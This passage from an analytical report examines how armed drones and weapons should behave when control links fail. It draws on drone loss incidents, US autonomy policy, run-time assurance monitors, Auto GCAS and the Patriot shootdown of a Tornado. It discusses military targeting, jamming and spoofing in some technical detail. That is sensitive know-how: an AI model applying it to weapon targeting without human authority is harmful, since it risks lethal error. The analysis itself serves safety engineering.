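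If every drone does the same thing after losing its link, civil air traffic controllers can clear the airspace ahead of it. But an enemy who learns the pattern can jam the drone and wait at its holding point. A military team may therefore need to vary the route between missions while still telling its own side where the drone will go.

### Drones that did not follow the plan

On 2 August 2010, operators lost contact with a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the aircraft should have returned to base by itself but veered north-west into restricted airspace near Washington. A Navy captain said it had flown 23 miles in the wrong direction (The Register, *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!*, 2010), and a Navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles from the capital (CBS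 News, *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*).

The helicopter failed to carry out its preplanned return. In AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, a Navy commander explained that the program should have brought it back to the airfield immediately. The Navy blamed a software anomaly, which The Register says combined with a user action. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. The Navy then restricted flights and developed a software correction.

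FlightGlobal also reports that the Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. That total is little help in judging the lost-link routine, whose reliability depends on how often it works when the link drops. If the link had dropped ten times in those hours, one failure of the routine would mean a failure rate of 10 per cent.

On 13 September 2009, the crew of an armed MQ-9 Reaper lost control of it during a combat mission over Afghanistan, and it stayed on a course that would take it out of the country, according to U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009). An Air Force spokesman said in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* that commanders exhausted all options to regain control before they ordered a pilot to fire on the aircraft.

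Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) gives more detail, from Pentagon documents that WikiLeaks had published. The Reaper was heading for Tajikistan when a missile from an F-15E fighter destroyed its engine. The controller then regained the link at the last minute and steered the aircraft into a remote mountainside. The Air Force reported no civilian injuries.

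Repeated attempts to reconnect to the Reaper did not work in time, and no preplanned route turned the aircraft away from the border. The public accounts do not establish whether the drone did not follow its planned route, did not detect that it had lost its link, or followed a bad plan. The repair depends on the cause, since a better route would not help a drone that never starts to fly it.

The third case is the Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealthy drone that a Russian fighter shot down over Ukraine on 5 October 2024. It had flown uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory, according to RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024). Janes cites Russian news reports in which unnamed defence officials said that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that the accompanying aircraft shot it down for safety. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s stealth drone program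 suffers major setback due to costly friendly fire* reported that the British defence ministry also judged that Russia had probably lost control of the drone and decided to destroy it.

Russia had published no official account when Janes wrote, so the first failure could have been in the link, the flight controls or something else. The final step more clearly failed, because the drone neither returned nor ended its flight on the Russian side, and the fighter destroyed it too late to protect the technology. Ukrainian forces recovered large, fairly intact pieces, according to The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024). A self-destruct charge that still worked might have left less to recover.

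Three losses of the MQ-1B Predator, a smaller relative of the Reaper, have more official documentation. In June 2015, leaking fuel caught fire in the engine compartment of one aircraft. U.S. Air Force investigators concluded that the fire damaged the electrical system, the data link and the flight controls, so the Predator could not fly its lost-link route. This was a common-cause failure, because the same fire cut the link and disabled the aircraft's response to losing it.

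On 21 August 2017 another Predator lost its satellite link after leaving Incirlik in Turkey. It crashed without attempting its preprogrammed emergency mission, according to C4ISRNET's *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017*. Two weeks later a third crew lost control of its aircraft about 16 hours into a mission, as Aviation Today (2019) reported. U.S. Air Force investigators could not determine why the crew never regained the link, and nobody had found the wreckage when the investigation ended.

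The public findings do not show whether that third Predator's lost-link route failed. A separate beacon with its own battery could have reported the aircraft's position after the main link was lost, giving searchers somewhere to look and engineers some evidence about which step to fix.

These cases all involve drones that went missing or astray. Routine successes don't make the news, so the cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They do cast doubt on any safety argument that assumes a drone will always return as planned after losing its link.

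### The clause on lost communications

The routines so far concern where a drone flies. For an armed drone, the team also has to decide which targets it may attack while operators cannot reach it. The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on board uncrewed platforms or integrated with them. If communications degraded or failed, the weapon could not select and engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

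The clause barred a weapon from switching to new targets but allowed it to continue against one that an operator had already chosen. Meeting the clause was also only a condition for avoiding senior review, so a weapon that did not meet it could still go ahead if senior reviewers approved it.

The 2023 text drops the clause, but part of its effect survives in the Department of Defense's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. A drone programmed to start choosing targets when an enemy jams it therefore has an autonomous mode, which normally requires senior review.

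The protection then depends on someone classifying the drone correctly and on the review taking place. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Nobody may have proposed a weapon that needed it, but there is little public evidence of how strict the reviewers would be.

The deletion also removed a requirement that engineers could test almost word for word. A tester could cut the link, put a vehicle the operator had not selected in front of the weapon, and check that it did not attack. The phrase "intended to" concerns the designers' purpose, so a weapon that switches to the wrong vehicle because of a software error could still meet that wording. A programme can close this gap by writing the old clause into its own specification and extending it to any weapon whose operator must approve each target.

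### Guidance for the last stretch in Ukraine

Jamming in the war in Ukraine has made it common for drones to attack without a control link. Small attack drones fly low, where the ground blocks radio signals, and they often head for a vehicle or trench with a jammer nearby. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last part of the flight, when the operator needs it to steer.

By 2025 both armies were using two remedies. One is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the operator keeps the video feed and the controls. However, the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. The other remedy is onboard terminal guidance, in which the drone steers itself during the last part of its flight.

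The operator of a drone with terminal guidance marks a target on the video while the link still works. The software stores the pattern of pixels inside the mark, searches each new frame for the best match, and steers to keep the target in view. The drone needs no further signal. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 had a comparable ability.

The Pentagon treats terminal guidance onto a selected target as semi-autonomous, provided the operator keeps control over the selection. That is reasonable for a truck standing alone in a field, but less clearly so when the software has a poor match for the target. If the truck drives behind a barn and a similar one comes out the other side, the software may attach the old track to the new truck. Its records would show one continuous target, but the drone would be attacking a vehicle no operator had selected.

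A tracker can also drift off its target gradually. Many trackers update the stored pattern as the view changes, because a truck looks different from 50 metres than from 500. Small mistakes in each update can add up until the tracker is following the wall of a house behind the truck. A cautious design would therefore stop updating when the match falls below a set quality. If the match did not recover within a few frames, it would treat the target as lost and not search for a replacement.

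### Whether to continue after the link drops

If the tracker works perfectly and the operator chose a lawful target, neither version of the American directive requires the drone to abort just because the link fails before impact. The drone must end the engagement or obtain input only if it cannot keep to the commander's limits, which might include a working link.

One argument for letting a drone continue an attack after it loses its link is that a person has already decided to attack. Artillery crews cannot recall a shell, and armed forces have long used homing missiles that need no contact after launch. A drone that finishes an attack without a link is more like those weapons than like a machine that selects its own targets.

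If every drone aborts when it loses its link, adversaries also have an incentive to use jammers, because a cheap jammer protects whatever is next to it, including a rocket launcher about to fire on a town. Aborting can itself cause harm. A small drone on a one-way flight may not have enough battery to return, so it would come down elsewhere with its warhead.

The case for aborting is that the operator can no longer see whether the situation has changed. An ambulance may pull up beside the truck, or the truck's crew may climb out with their hands raised. The legal duty to cancel an attack depends on such changes becoming apparent, which they can't do for the operator while the link is down. Continuing may not break the rule, but it relies on a judgement made before the link was lost, which is more likely to be out of date the longer the link stays down.

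The comparison with artillery also has limits. A shell makes no decisions in flight, and its crew know before firing that they cannot stop it. A drone operator may have launched with less certainty, expecting to be able to look again over the link. If the link is lost and the drone continues, the launch was the final decision, though the operator did not know it. Telling operators before launch which drones will continue without a link would let them apply a stricter standard to launching those drones.

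Planners can estimate how long a drone will fly without supervision from the jammer's range. In this illustration, the drone flies at 30 metres a second towards a parked truck, and someone approaches the truck once every ten minutes on average. If arrivals are random, the chance that at least one person arrives during t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/600).

| Distance at which the link fails | Time without supervision | Chance that someone arrives |
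|---|---|---|
| 500 metres | 17 seconds | 2.7% |
| 1 kilometre | 33 seconds | 5.4% |
| 3 kilometres | 100 seconds | 15% |

A team could use such figures to set an expiry time for the operator's confirmation. If commanders accept at most a 5 per cent chance of a new arrival, the confirmation expires after about 31 seconds, or 920 metres of flight. The drone would continue if the link failed within that distance of the target and abort if it failed farther out. A truck on a market street would need a much shorter limit than one in a minefield, so planners would have to set the limit for each mission.

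The expiry time should also account for the drone's own camera. Software that can follow a truck can often detect when something new moves next to the truck, even if it can't tell an ambulance from a fuel lorry. Any such change could trigger an abort while the drone still has room to turn away. This would not help with changes the software cannot recognise, such as a surrender, and an enemy could exploit the rule by driving a decoy up to the target.

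Continuing is therefore easiest to defend when the link has been down only briefly, the last confirmation is recent, the track is unbroken and civilians are unlikely to be present. A rule that every drone must continue, or that every drone must abort, leaves out most of what determines the risk. But a conditional rule works only as well as the drone can check the conditions without help. If it can't measure how long the link has been down or tell whether it still has the right truck, it should abort.

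### Manual control as the fallback

Some policymakers would avoid this choice by returning control to a person whenever jamming disrupts a weapon. The Senate's defence bill takes this approach in its item on mechanisms for manual control. The idea is appealing because people can notice things that a tracker misses. In the preface to Williams and Scharre, *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO general summarises a chapter by Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez as showing that the best solution for many tasks combines human and autonomous control.

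The proposal works when the person and the weapon are in the same place. If an enemy jams the data that a ship's gun receives from other ships, a gunner on board can still take over through a cable. It can also work for an uncrewed system with a second control link that the jammer does not affect, such as a fibre-optic cable or a satellite link on a different frequency.

An operator cannot manually control an uncrewed system whose only link is down, because the system will not receive commands. Requiring manual control as the fallback in that situation makes the response depend on the link that has failed.

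In two of the incidents, people regained control, but only after a link returned. Operators recovered the Fire Scout by switching to another ground station, and the Reaper's controller regained the link in time to choose where the aircraft crashed. Until then, both aircraft flew under software control. The third Predator's crew never regained control. The public accounts do not blame an enemy jammer for any of these link losses. A jammer that covers the drone's receiver could block a second ground station as well as the first.

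A backup link should be judged only by how well it works in the conditions where the team will need it. Suppose a second radio works in 95 per cent of all flights but in only 20 per cent of those where jamming has disabled the first. When the first radio is jammed, the team has manual control in one flight in five, and the automatic routine has to handle the other four.

Policy changes have made the problem more common. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that its exemption for supervised defensive weapons assumed that people would be beside the weapon and could shut it down by hand. The 2023 version dropped the requirement that people be present, so the Pentagon no longer needs special approval to put such a weapon on an uncrewed vessel for the vessel's defence.

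If jamming cuts the link to that vessel, there is no crew aboard to flip a switch, and the weapon no longer fits the definition of an operator-supervised system. The directive does not specify what the weapon should do next. Holding fire would leave the vessel open to attack, but it has no crew to lose. That puts it in a much better position than the Stark, so holding fire is a sensible default unless other people depend on the vessel for protection.

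In a spoofing attack, the control link may still work, but the enemy may be using it to send commands. If a drone relaxes its checks so that any available station can take manual control, an impostor could take over. The drone should accept commands only from a station that proves its identity, even if it then refuses a genuine operator whose equipment has failed.

A workable requirement would separate the drone's immediate response to a lost link from the return to manual control. As soon as the link fails, the drone would enter a state that needs no outside help, with new attacks blocked and a valid route to follow. Manual control would resume only after an authenticated link returns and an operator has had time to understand the situation. The Senate's wording could allow this if officials read "mechanisms to enable manual control" to include flying to a place where the link works again.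 A contract should make that reading explicit and specify which state the drone stays in if the link never returns.

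## Building the monitor that triggers the fallback

A drone that has lost its link has to switch to its fallback without help. Designers often give this job to a run-time monitor rather than the main controller, because the main controller may be the part that has failed. They keep the monitor simple enough to check thoroughly.

### A simple check on a complex controller

Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain a common form of it, the Simplex architecture, which has four parts:

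- The primary controller carries out the mission. It can be a neural network, a large program or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- The backup controller performs a simple action, such as braking or levelling the wings.
- The monitor compares the system's position, speed and other measurements with its limits.
- The switch passes on the primary controller's commands until the monitor detects that a limit is at risk. It then passes on the backup's commands instead.

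Run-time assurance greatly reduces what engineers have to prove. Commercial aviation requires stringent evidence of safety for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, and engineers can rarely produce it for a neural network. With run-time assurance, they prove instead that the backup, monitor and switch work. That proof holds whatever the primary controller does, so a team could retrain the network without repeating it.

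The primary controller still has to be reasonably good. If a drone boat's controller heads for the edge of its patrol area every few minutes, the monitor will keep it inside, but the boat will spend much of the day braking. The proof also covers only the limits that someone wrote down, so a monitor that keeps the boat in its patrol area will not stop it from hitting a yacht there.

### Switching while the backup can still work

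A monitor that triggers the fallback only when the boat crosses the boundary acts too late, because the boat can't stop instantly. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash.

The monitor therefore has to distinguish recoverable states from those that are merely allowed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as an allowed state from which the backup can keep all later states recoverable. The monitor has to trigger the switch to the backup while the system is still in a recoverable state.

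In an invented example, a drone boat heads straight for the edge of its patrol area at 20 metres a second. The monitor and engine take half a second to respond, and the boat then slows by 2 metres per second every second. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking, the stopping distance is:

v·t + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 2) = 10 + 100 = 110 metres

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the boat is still at least 110 metres from the edge. Of that distance, 10 metres is proportional to the boat's speed and 100 metres to the square of its speed, so doubling the speed would raise the total to 420 metres.

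That calculation assumes that the boat knows exactly where it is. If its position could be wrong by 15 metres, it might be 110 metres from the edge when its instruments show 125. The monitor has to assume the worst and switch at 125. Errors in the other measurements have similar effects:

| What the monitor allows for | Distance at which it must switch |
|---|---|
| No errors | 110 m |
| Position wrong by up to 15 m | 125 m |
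| Speed really 22 m/s | 132 m |
| Braking only 1.6 m/s², for example with a heavy load | 135 m |
| All three errors together | 177 m |

The monitor also needs a margin for the distance the boat can travel between checks, which is 2 metres at ten checks a second and 20 metres at one check a second.

A position error can grow during a mission. Suppose the boat is patrolling a channel one kilometre wide when it loses satellite navigation. It then estimates its position from its speed and heading, and the error grows by a metre every second. After six and a half minutes the error is 390 metres. Adding the 110-metre stopping distance gives 500 metres, so even in the middle of the channel the monitor cannot rule out that a boat heading for a bank is about to cross the edge. Slowing to 5 metres a second would cut the stopping distance to about 9 metres and give the boat more time to find its position.

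Spoofing is more dangerous than lost navigation because the receiver may report a small error while its position is wrong by kilometres. A monitor that relies only on the reported error can't correct for this. The monitor could also compare the satellite position with a radar bearing to a known landmark, and use the larger error estimate whenever they disagree.

#### Where the backup ends, and when it hands back

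The backup also has to end in a state that the system can maintain. If a boat stops five metres inside the boundary, a one-knot current towards the line would carry it across in about ten seconds. The boat needs enough power to hold its position, or a backup that turns it round. A winged drone's backup might end in a circle that it can fly until its fuel runs low.

The designers then have to decide when the primary controller gets control back. If the switch returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the boat may brake, regain a small margin, accelerate and brake again several times a minute. Requiring an extra margin, perhaps 30 metres, before returning control would reduce this repeated switching. The backup could also stay in control until a separate condition is met. For example, a gun's hold fire can end when a timer runs out, the gun passes a self-test or a person decides to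 end it.

For a boat, one short formula describes the boundary of the recoverable region. A fast aircraft can turn, climb and roll, so engineers often can't calculate its whole recoverable region in advance. They can approximate it with a simpler shape that fits inside. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such approximations take little computation to check but are conservative, so the backup takes over earlier than it needs to. Alternatively, the onboard computer can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the present state many times a second, and switch to the backup when the simulated path comes too close to a limit. This needs a more powerful computer and an accurate model of the vehicle.

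### Control barrier functions

The boat's Simplex monitor does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. It begins with a number h that measures the remaining safety margin. For the boat, ignoring the half-second delay, h is the distance to the edge minus the braking distance, v²/(2a). The filter allows only commands that satisfy:

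rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

The margin, h, can shrink no faster than a rate proportional to its current value. As h approaches zero, this limit also approaches zero, so the margin never becomes negative. The filter outputs the permitted command closest to the primary controller's command.

Suppose k is 0.2 per second. At 20 metres a second, the boat uses up 20 metres of margin every second, which the rule allows only while h is at least 100 metres. The filter therefore starts braking 200 metres from the edge. At the same speed, it would require half of the boat's braking power with 50 metres of margin left, and full braking power with none. A larger k delays the intervention but makes it more abrupt. With k at 1 per second, braking would begin 120 metres from the edge.

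The guarantee depends on the boat always having a command that satisfies the rule. If weed on the propeller halves the braking, there may be no such command. The mathematics also usually treats time as continuous. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines such as robots, warns that such guarantees do not automatically extend to computers that sample their sensors at intervals or act after a delay.

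#### Barrier functions in the air

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2024 flight test of such a filter on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified for testing flight software. The test shows how well this approach can work and where the real aircraft's behaviour departs from the mathematics. The filter blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. The backup's share is close to zero when the margin is large and rises to 100 per cent at the limit.

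The team completed 14 test points in five flights, with a pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test the filter enforced a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. In another test the pilot pulled hard on the stick to exceed a limit of 4 g, four times the force of gravity. The filter never commanded more than 4 g, but the aircraft briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g.

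The team's simplified model of the aircraft had predicted no overshoot. Overshooting a 4 g limit by a fraction of a g does no harm, but a designer who needs a hard limit should set the filter's limit slightly lower. A human pilot gave the commands in all the tests. The filter's mathematics does not depend on who gives the commands, but a neural network might give some that a pilot would not think of.

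Filtering commands does not always help. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two safeguards for small drones that use learned software to keep apart when satellite navigation is poor. Both estimate the worst case consistent with the uncertain positions. One uses that estimate in a barrier function that overrides unsafe commands, and produced no measurable improvement. The other gives the estimate to the learned software as if it were the true position, and cut near mid-air collisions by 90 per cent.

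The paper attributes the difference to planning. The learned software resolved conflicts through a sequence of moves, and the barrier function disrupted that sequence because it considered only one step at a time. When the software received the pessimistic position, it could still plan the whole sequence. But this second safeguard relies on the learned software to respond sensibly, and nobody has proved that it will. An armed drone could use both safeguards, with pessimistic positions to avoid most conflicts and a separate hard limit for the few that remain.

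### The system that pulls fighters away from the ground

The best-documented run-time monitor on a military aircraft is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It prevents crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often after losing consciousness or becoming disoriented. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) counts 34 such crashes of US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 per cent of all F-16 pilot fatalities to such crashes. The company developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, and it entered service on F-16s in late 2014.

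Auto GCAS repeatedly uses the aircraft's position and performance to calculate the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began at that moment, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path touches the terrain profile, which includes a safety buffer, the autopilot takes over. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at a nominal 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, according to Edwards AFB, which helped test the system. Auto GCAS therefore uses the look-ahead method with a single backup manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from training.

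In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The cockpit gave spoken warnings and his instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover, but neither could help an unconscious pilot. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

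#### Why avoiding collisions ranks third

The collision avoidance system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. This order makes sense because an F-16 spends almost all of its flying time in no danger of hitting the ground, and during that time an activation can only do harm.

FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that "do no harm" means the system must not make flying less safe. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, when the wing is at too steep an angle to the airflow, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. A fault in the navigation unit, for example, could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Under "do not interfere", it does not activate during landings. The designers accepted the gap in protection that each exclusion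 leaves.

The refuelling rule is an interlock for an aircraft that is connected to another. A similar rule might have prevented the towing accident at Channel Islands Harbor. A sensor on the towing point could have blocked the engine while the rope was attached.

Auto GCAS can stay inactive after a fault because a pilot is still flying the aircraft, but this reason does not apply to every weapon. When the monitor on an uncrewed boat fails, there may be nobody in control of the primary controller, so the failure should itself trigger the fallback. A ship's gun is a harder case because holding fire after a monitor fault could leave the ship undefended.

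#### Limiting nuisance activations

The catalogue summary of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Pilots can turn the system off, which removes its protection, and one told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so.

To define a nuisance activation, engineers needed to know when a pilot would have reacted. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing and their anxiety. The engineers measured "time available", which is zero when the recovery would just scrape the ground, and set the criterion at 1.5 seconds. An activation with less than 1.5 seconds available is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already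 have pulled up.

Auto GCAS therefore has a window of 1.5 seconds in which it can act late enough not to annoy the pilot but early enough to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. Errors in the map, the position and the predicted path all have to fit inside that window. The pilot can choose a normal mode or a mode for flying very low, whose smaller buffers cause fewer nuisance activations but give less protection.

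The system must produce so few false alarms because real emergencies are rare. It has made about one save a year since 2014. Suppose the 600 or so American F-16s that carry it each fly 200 hours a year, or 120,000 hours in all. If it produced one false recovery every 1,000 hours, pilots would experience about 120 false recoveries for every real one.

A weapon's monitor needs a study equivalent to the 1.5-second study. For a hold-fire monitor on a ship's gun, engineers could show experienced crews recordings of engagements in which faults develop, and measure when the crews would stop the gun. If the monitor activated before that point, the activation would count as a nuisance.

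#### The override and the record

A pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually or turn the whole system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system. But a disoriented pilot may feel certain the aircraft is climbing when it is diving, and might cancel a correct recovery. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the team that tested an early version at first let pilots override it at all times, but changed its attitude after extensive tests and discussions with F-22 test pilots. The system in service still has an override.

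The choice of override for a weapon depends on what it would let the crew do. Letting them cancel a hold fire restores their defence if the monitor is wrong, but also lets them fire on a friendly aircraft if the monitor is right. A design could let the crew cancel a hold caused by a minor sensor disagreement, but require a second person's agreement when the monitor has detected a friendly aircraft's identification signal.

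Auto GCAS finished development testing in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. In December 2026, Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in service (one aircraft evidently had two people on board), as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel will install the system on its own F-16s. The US Navy plans to fit it to Super Hornets and Growlers, Aviation Week reported in September 2026.

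The count of saves leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it can't provide a success rate. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an Air Force Research Laboratory page, estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths caused by flying into terrain. Even if that figure is somewhat optimistic, the saves are strong evidence that a simple monitor can take control from a person at the right moment. Terrain is an unusually favourable case, though, because it doesn't move, the Air Force has mapped it, and nobody is disguising it.

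### Why a wrong target is harder to detect than a wrong position

The boat's monitor works because the boat can measure its speed and its distance from the edge, and the point at which it has to brake can be calculated from these. A monitor for identification has to use indirect evidence, because no sensor can measure whether a target is the wrong one and no formula can distinguish a fishing boat from a missile boat.

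It also has to act at a different time. A boat that starts to leave its area can still turn back, but nobody can recall a fired round. The last recoverable state comes before the gun fires, so the monitor has to check each engagement in advance. With a guided missile or an attack drone, that state comes later, when the weapon has just enough room left to turn away.

The classifier's confidence score, the obvious evidence for the monitor to use, can be very high when the classifier is wrong. A typical classifier calculates a raw score for each category and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If its only categories are military and civilian, it has to divide the 100 per cent between them even when the camera is pointing at an oil platform.

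Let s be the raw score for "military" minus the raw score for "civilian". A common formula for the confidence in "military" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This gives 88 per cent when s is 2, 99.3 per cent when s is 5 and 99.995 per cent when s is 10. If the classifier has learned that tall metal structures on deck suggest a missile boat, the fishing boat's tall crane could push s higher than any missile boat in the training photographs did. The classifier would then be more confident that the fishing boat is military than that a real missile boat is.

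A monitor that blocks fire whenever confidence is below 95 per cent would stop many doubtful cases but allow this one. Raising the threshold to 99.9 per cent would not help and would block some correct identifications.

### Detecting unfamiliar objects

Engineers can add a second check that does not use the label and instead measures how much a new image differs from the training images. One way is to convert each image into a list of numbers describing its main features, then calculate the distance from the new image to its nearest neighbours in the training set. If the distance is above a threshold, the monitor classes the object as unfamiliar and blocks the engagement or refers the decision to an operator.

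Conformal prediction is one way to set the threshold. Suppose a team calculates this distance for each of 99 photographs of familiar boats that it did not use in training. If a new photograph comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most unusual. An alarm that sounds only when a new photograph is more unusual than all 99 will therefore have a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent.

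*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor for test pilots who fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is partly unknown. The monitor, built and calibrated with simulated flights, uses conformal prediction to warn of safety-limit violations early enough for the pilot to abort. Its statistical guarantee is useful because it does not require a perfect model of the danger, but real flights must resemble the simulated ones. The guarantee could be invalid if the aircraft behaves in a way the simulator left out.

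That condition causes more trouble for target identification. The calibration controls how often the alarm sounds for familiar boats, but it does not establish how often it sounds for unfamiliar ones, because the team has no representative sample of objects it has not thought of. A change in the weather can also invalidate the false alarm rate. If the team took its 99 photographs in summer, fog might make every boat look unfamiliar.

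Suppose a patrol boat meets 1,000 vessels, five of them of unfamiliar types. The alarm sounds for 1 per cent of the familiar vessels and 80 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, so there are about ten false alarms and four correct ones, and one unfamiliar vessel passes without an alarm. Ten unnecessary checks are a small burden if each alarm only means that an operator must look at the video, but the same error rate may be unacceptable if the link is down and each alarm blocks the boat's only defence.

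The check can also miss the most important mistakes. If it uses the classifier's description of the image, it may record the fishing boat's crane as a missile launcher, so the boat will seem similar to the missile boats in the training set. *Physical AI* therefore calls for evidence about a learned check's calibration, coverage and timing. For the patrol boat, the team would have to show that the alarm rates are accurate, that the trials included the kinds of vessel and weather the boat will meet, and that the check finishes before the gun has to fire.

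#### Checks that do not depend on the classifier

Running the same classifier on three computers protects against a broken computer but not against a bad training set. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that learned components often share design faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces this risk. It extends the Simplex architecture from steering to perception, the software that identifies objects in sensor data, and lets the learned and verified parts work together.

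For the patrol boat, a second sensor could turn part of the identification problem into a measurement. Suppose a laser measures the distance to the vessel as 300 metres, and the camera image shows that it spans 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees). If the vessel is side-on, it is about 300 × 0.04 = 12 metres long. If the authorised targets are missile boats at least 50 metres long, the monitor can block the attack however confident the classifier is. However, a 50-metre boat seen almost end-on can also appear 12 metres long, so the monitor should allow for the angle of view and wait for a better view if it can't rule out a longer boat.

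Measurement errors matter here, as they did at the edge of the patrol area. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), on systems that can observe only part of their situation, cites research showing that better estimates allow less cautious filters. If the laser's range could be wrong by 5 per cent, the 12-metre vessel might be 12.6 metres long, which makes no difference, but the same error would matter if the team had to distinguish 50-metre missile boats from 48-metre trawlers.

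Such checks can reject a target but not confirm one. A 55-metre ferry would pass the length check, so the team would need others, such as whether the vessel is transmitting a civilian identification signal. An enemy can transmit a false signal to avoid attack, so a system that always holds fire on vessels sending a civilian signal could let an attacker through. The designers have to decide how much protection to give up for each check, as they do when they set the firing threshold.

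A monitor can prevent some targeting mistakes without identifying the target. When the Jarrett's gun fired at chaff, some of its rounds hit the Missouri, a friendly battleship whose position the crew could have known. A monitor that blocked fire towards the Missouri would have protected it without having to recognise chaff, but it would also have stopped the gun from firing at a real missile coming from that direction.

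## Why supervisors fail to intervene

When a monitor cannot determine whether a weapon has the right target, designers often leave the decision to an operator. This helps only if the operator can judge the target better than the machine can in the time available. Between 1988 and 2024, American crews with the authority to hold fire shot down an Iranian airliner, a British fighter-bomber and two US Navy jets. The crews made these mistakes for different reasons, which need different remedies.

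### The Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, fires only with an operator's consent in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the air is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which left too little time for a person to take part in each step.

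On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them.

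The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a coded reply, and got no answer. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could also have queried an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft were using, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay with another battery and could not see the wider air picture.

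The crew checked the computer's classification, but this added almost nothing because the lack of an IFF reply was already one of the characteristics the computer used to recognise a hostile missile. Repeating the IFF check could not expose the error, though a track from another unit might have. The RAF's board of inquiry thought that a crew with a better picture would have been more likely to identify the Tornado as friendly. Waiting would probably also have exposed the error, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

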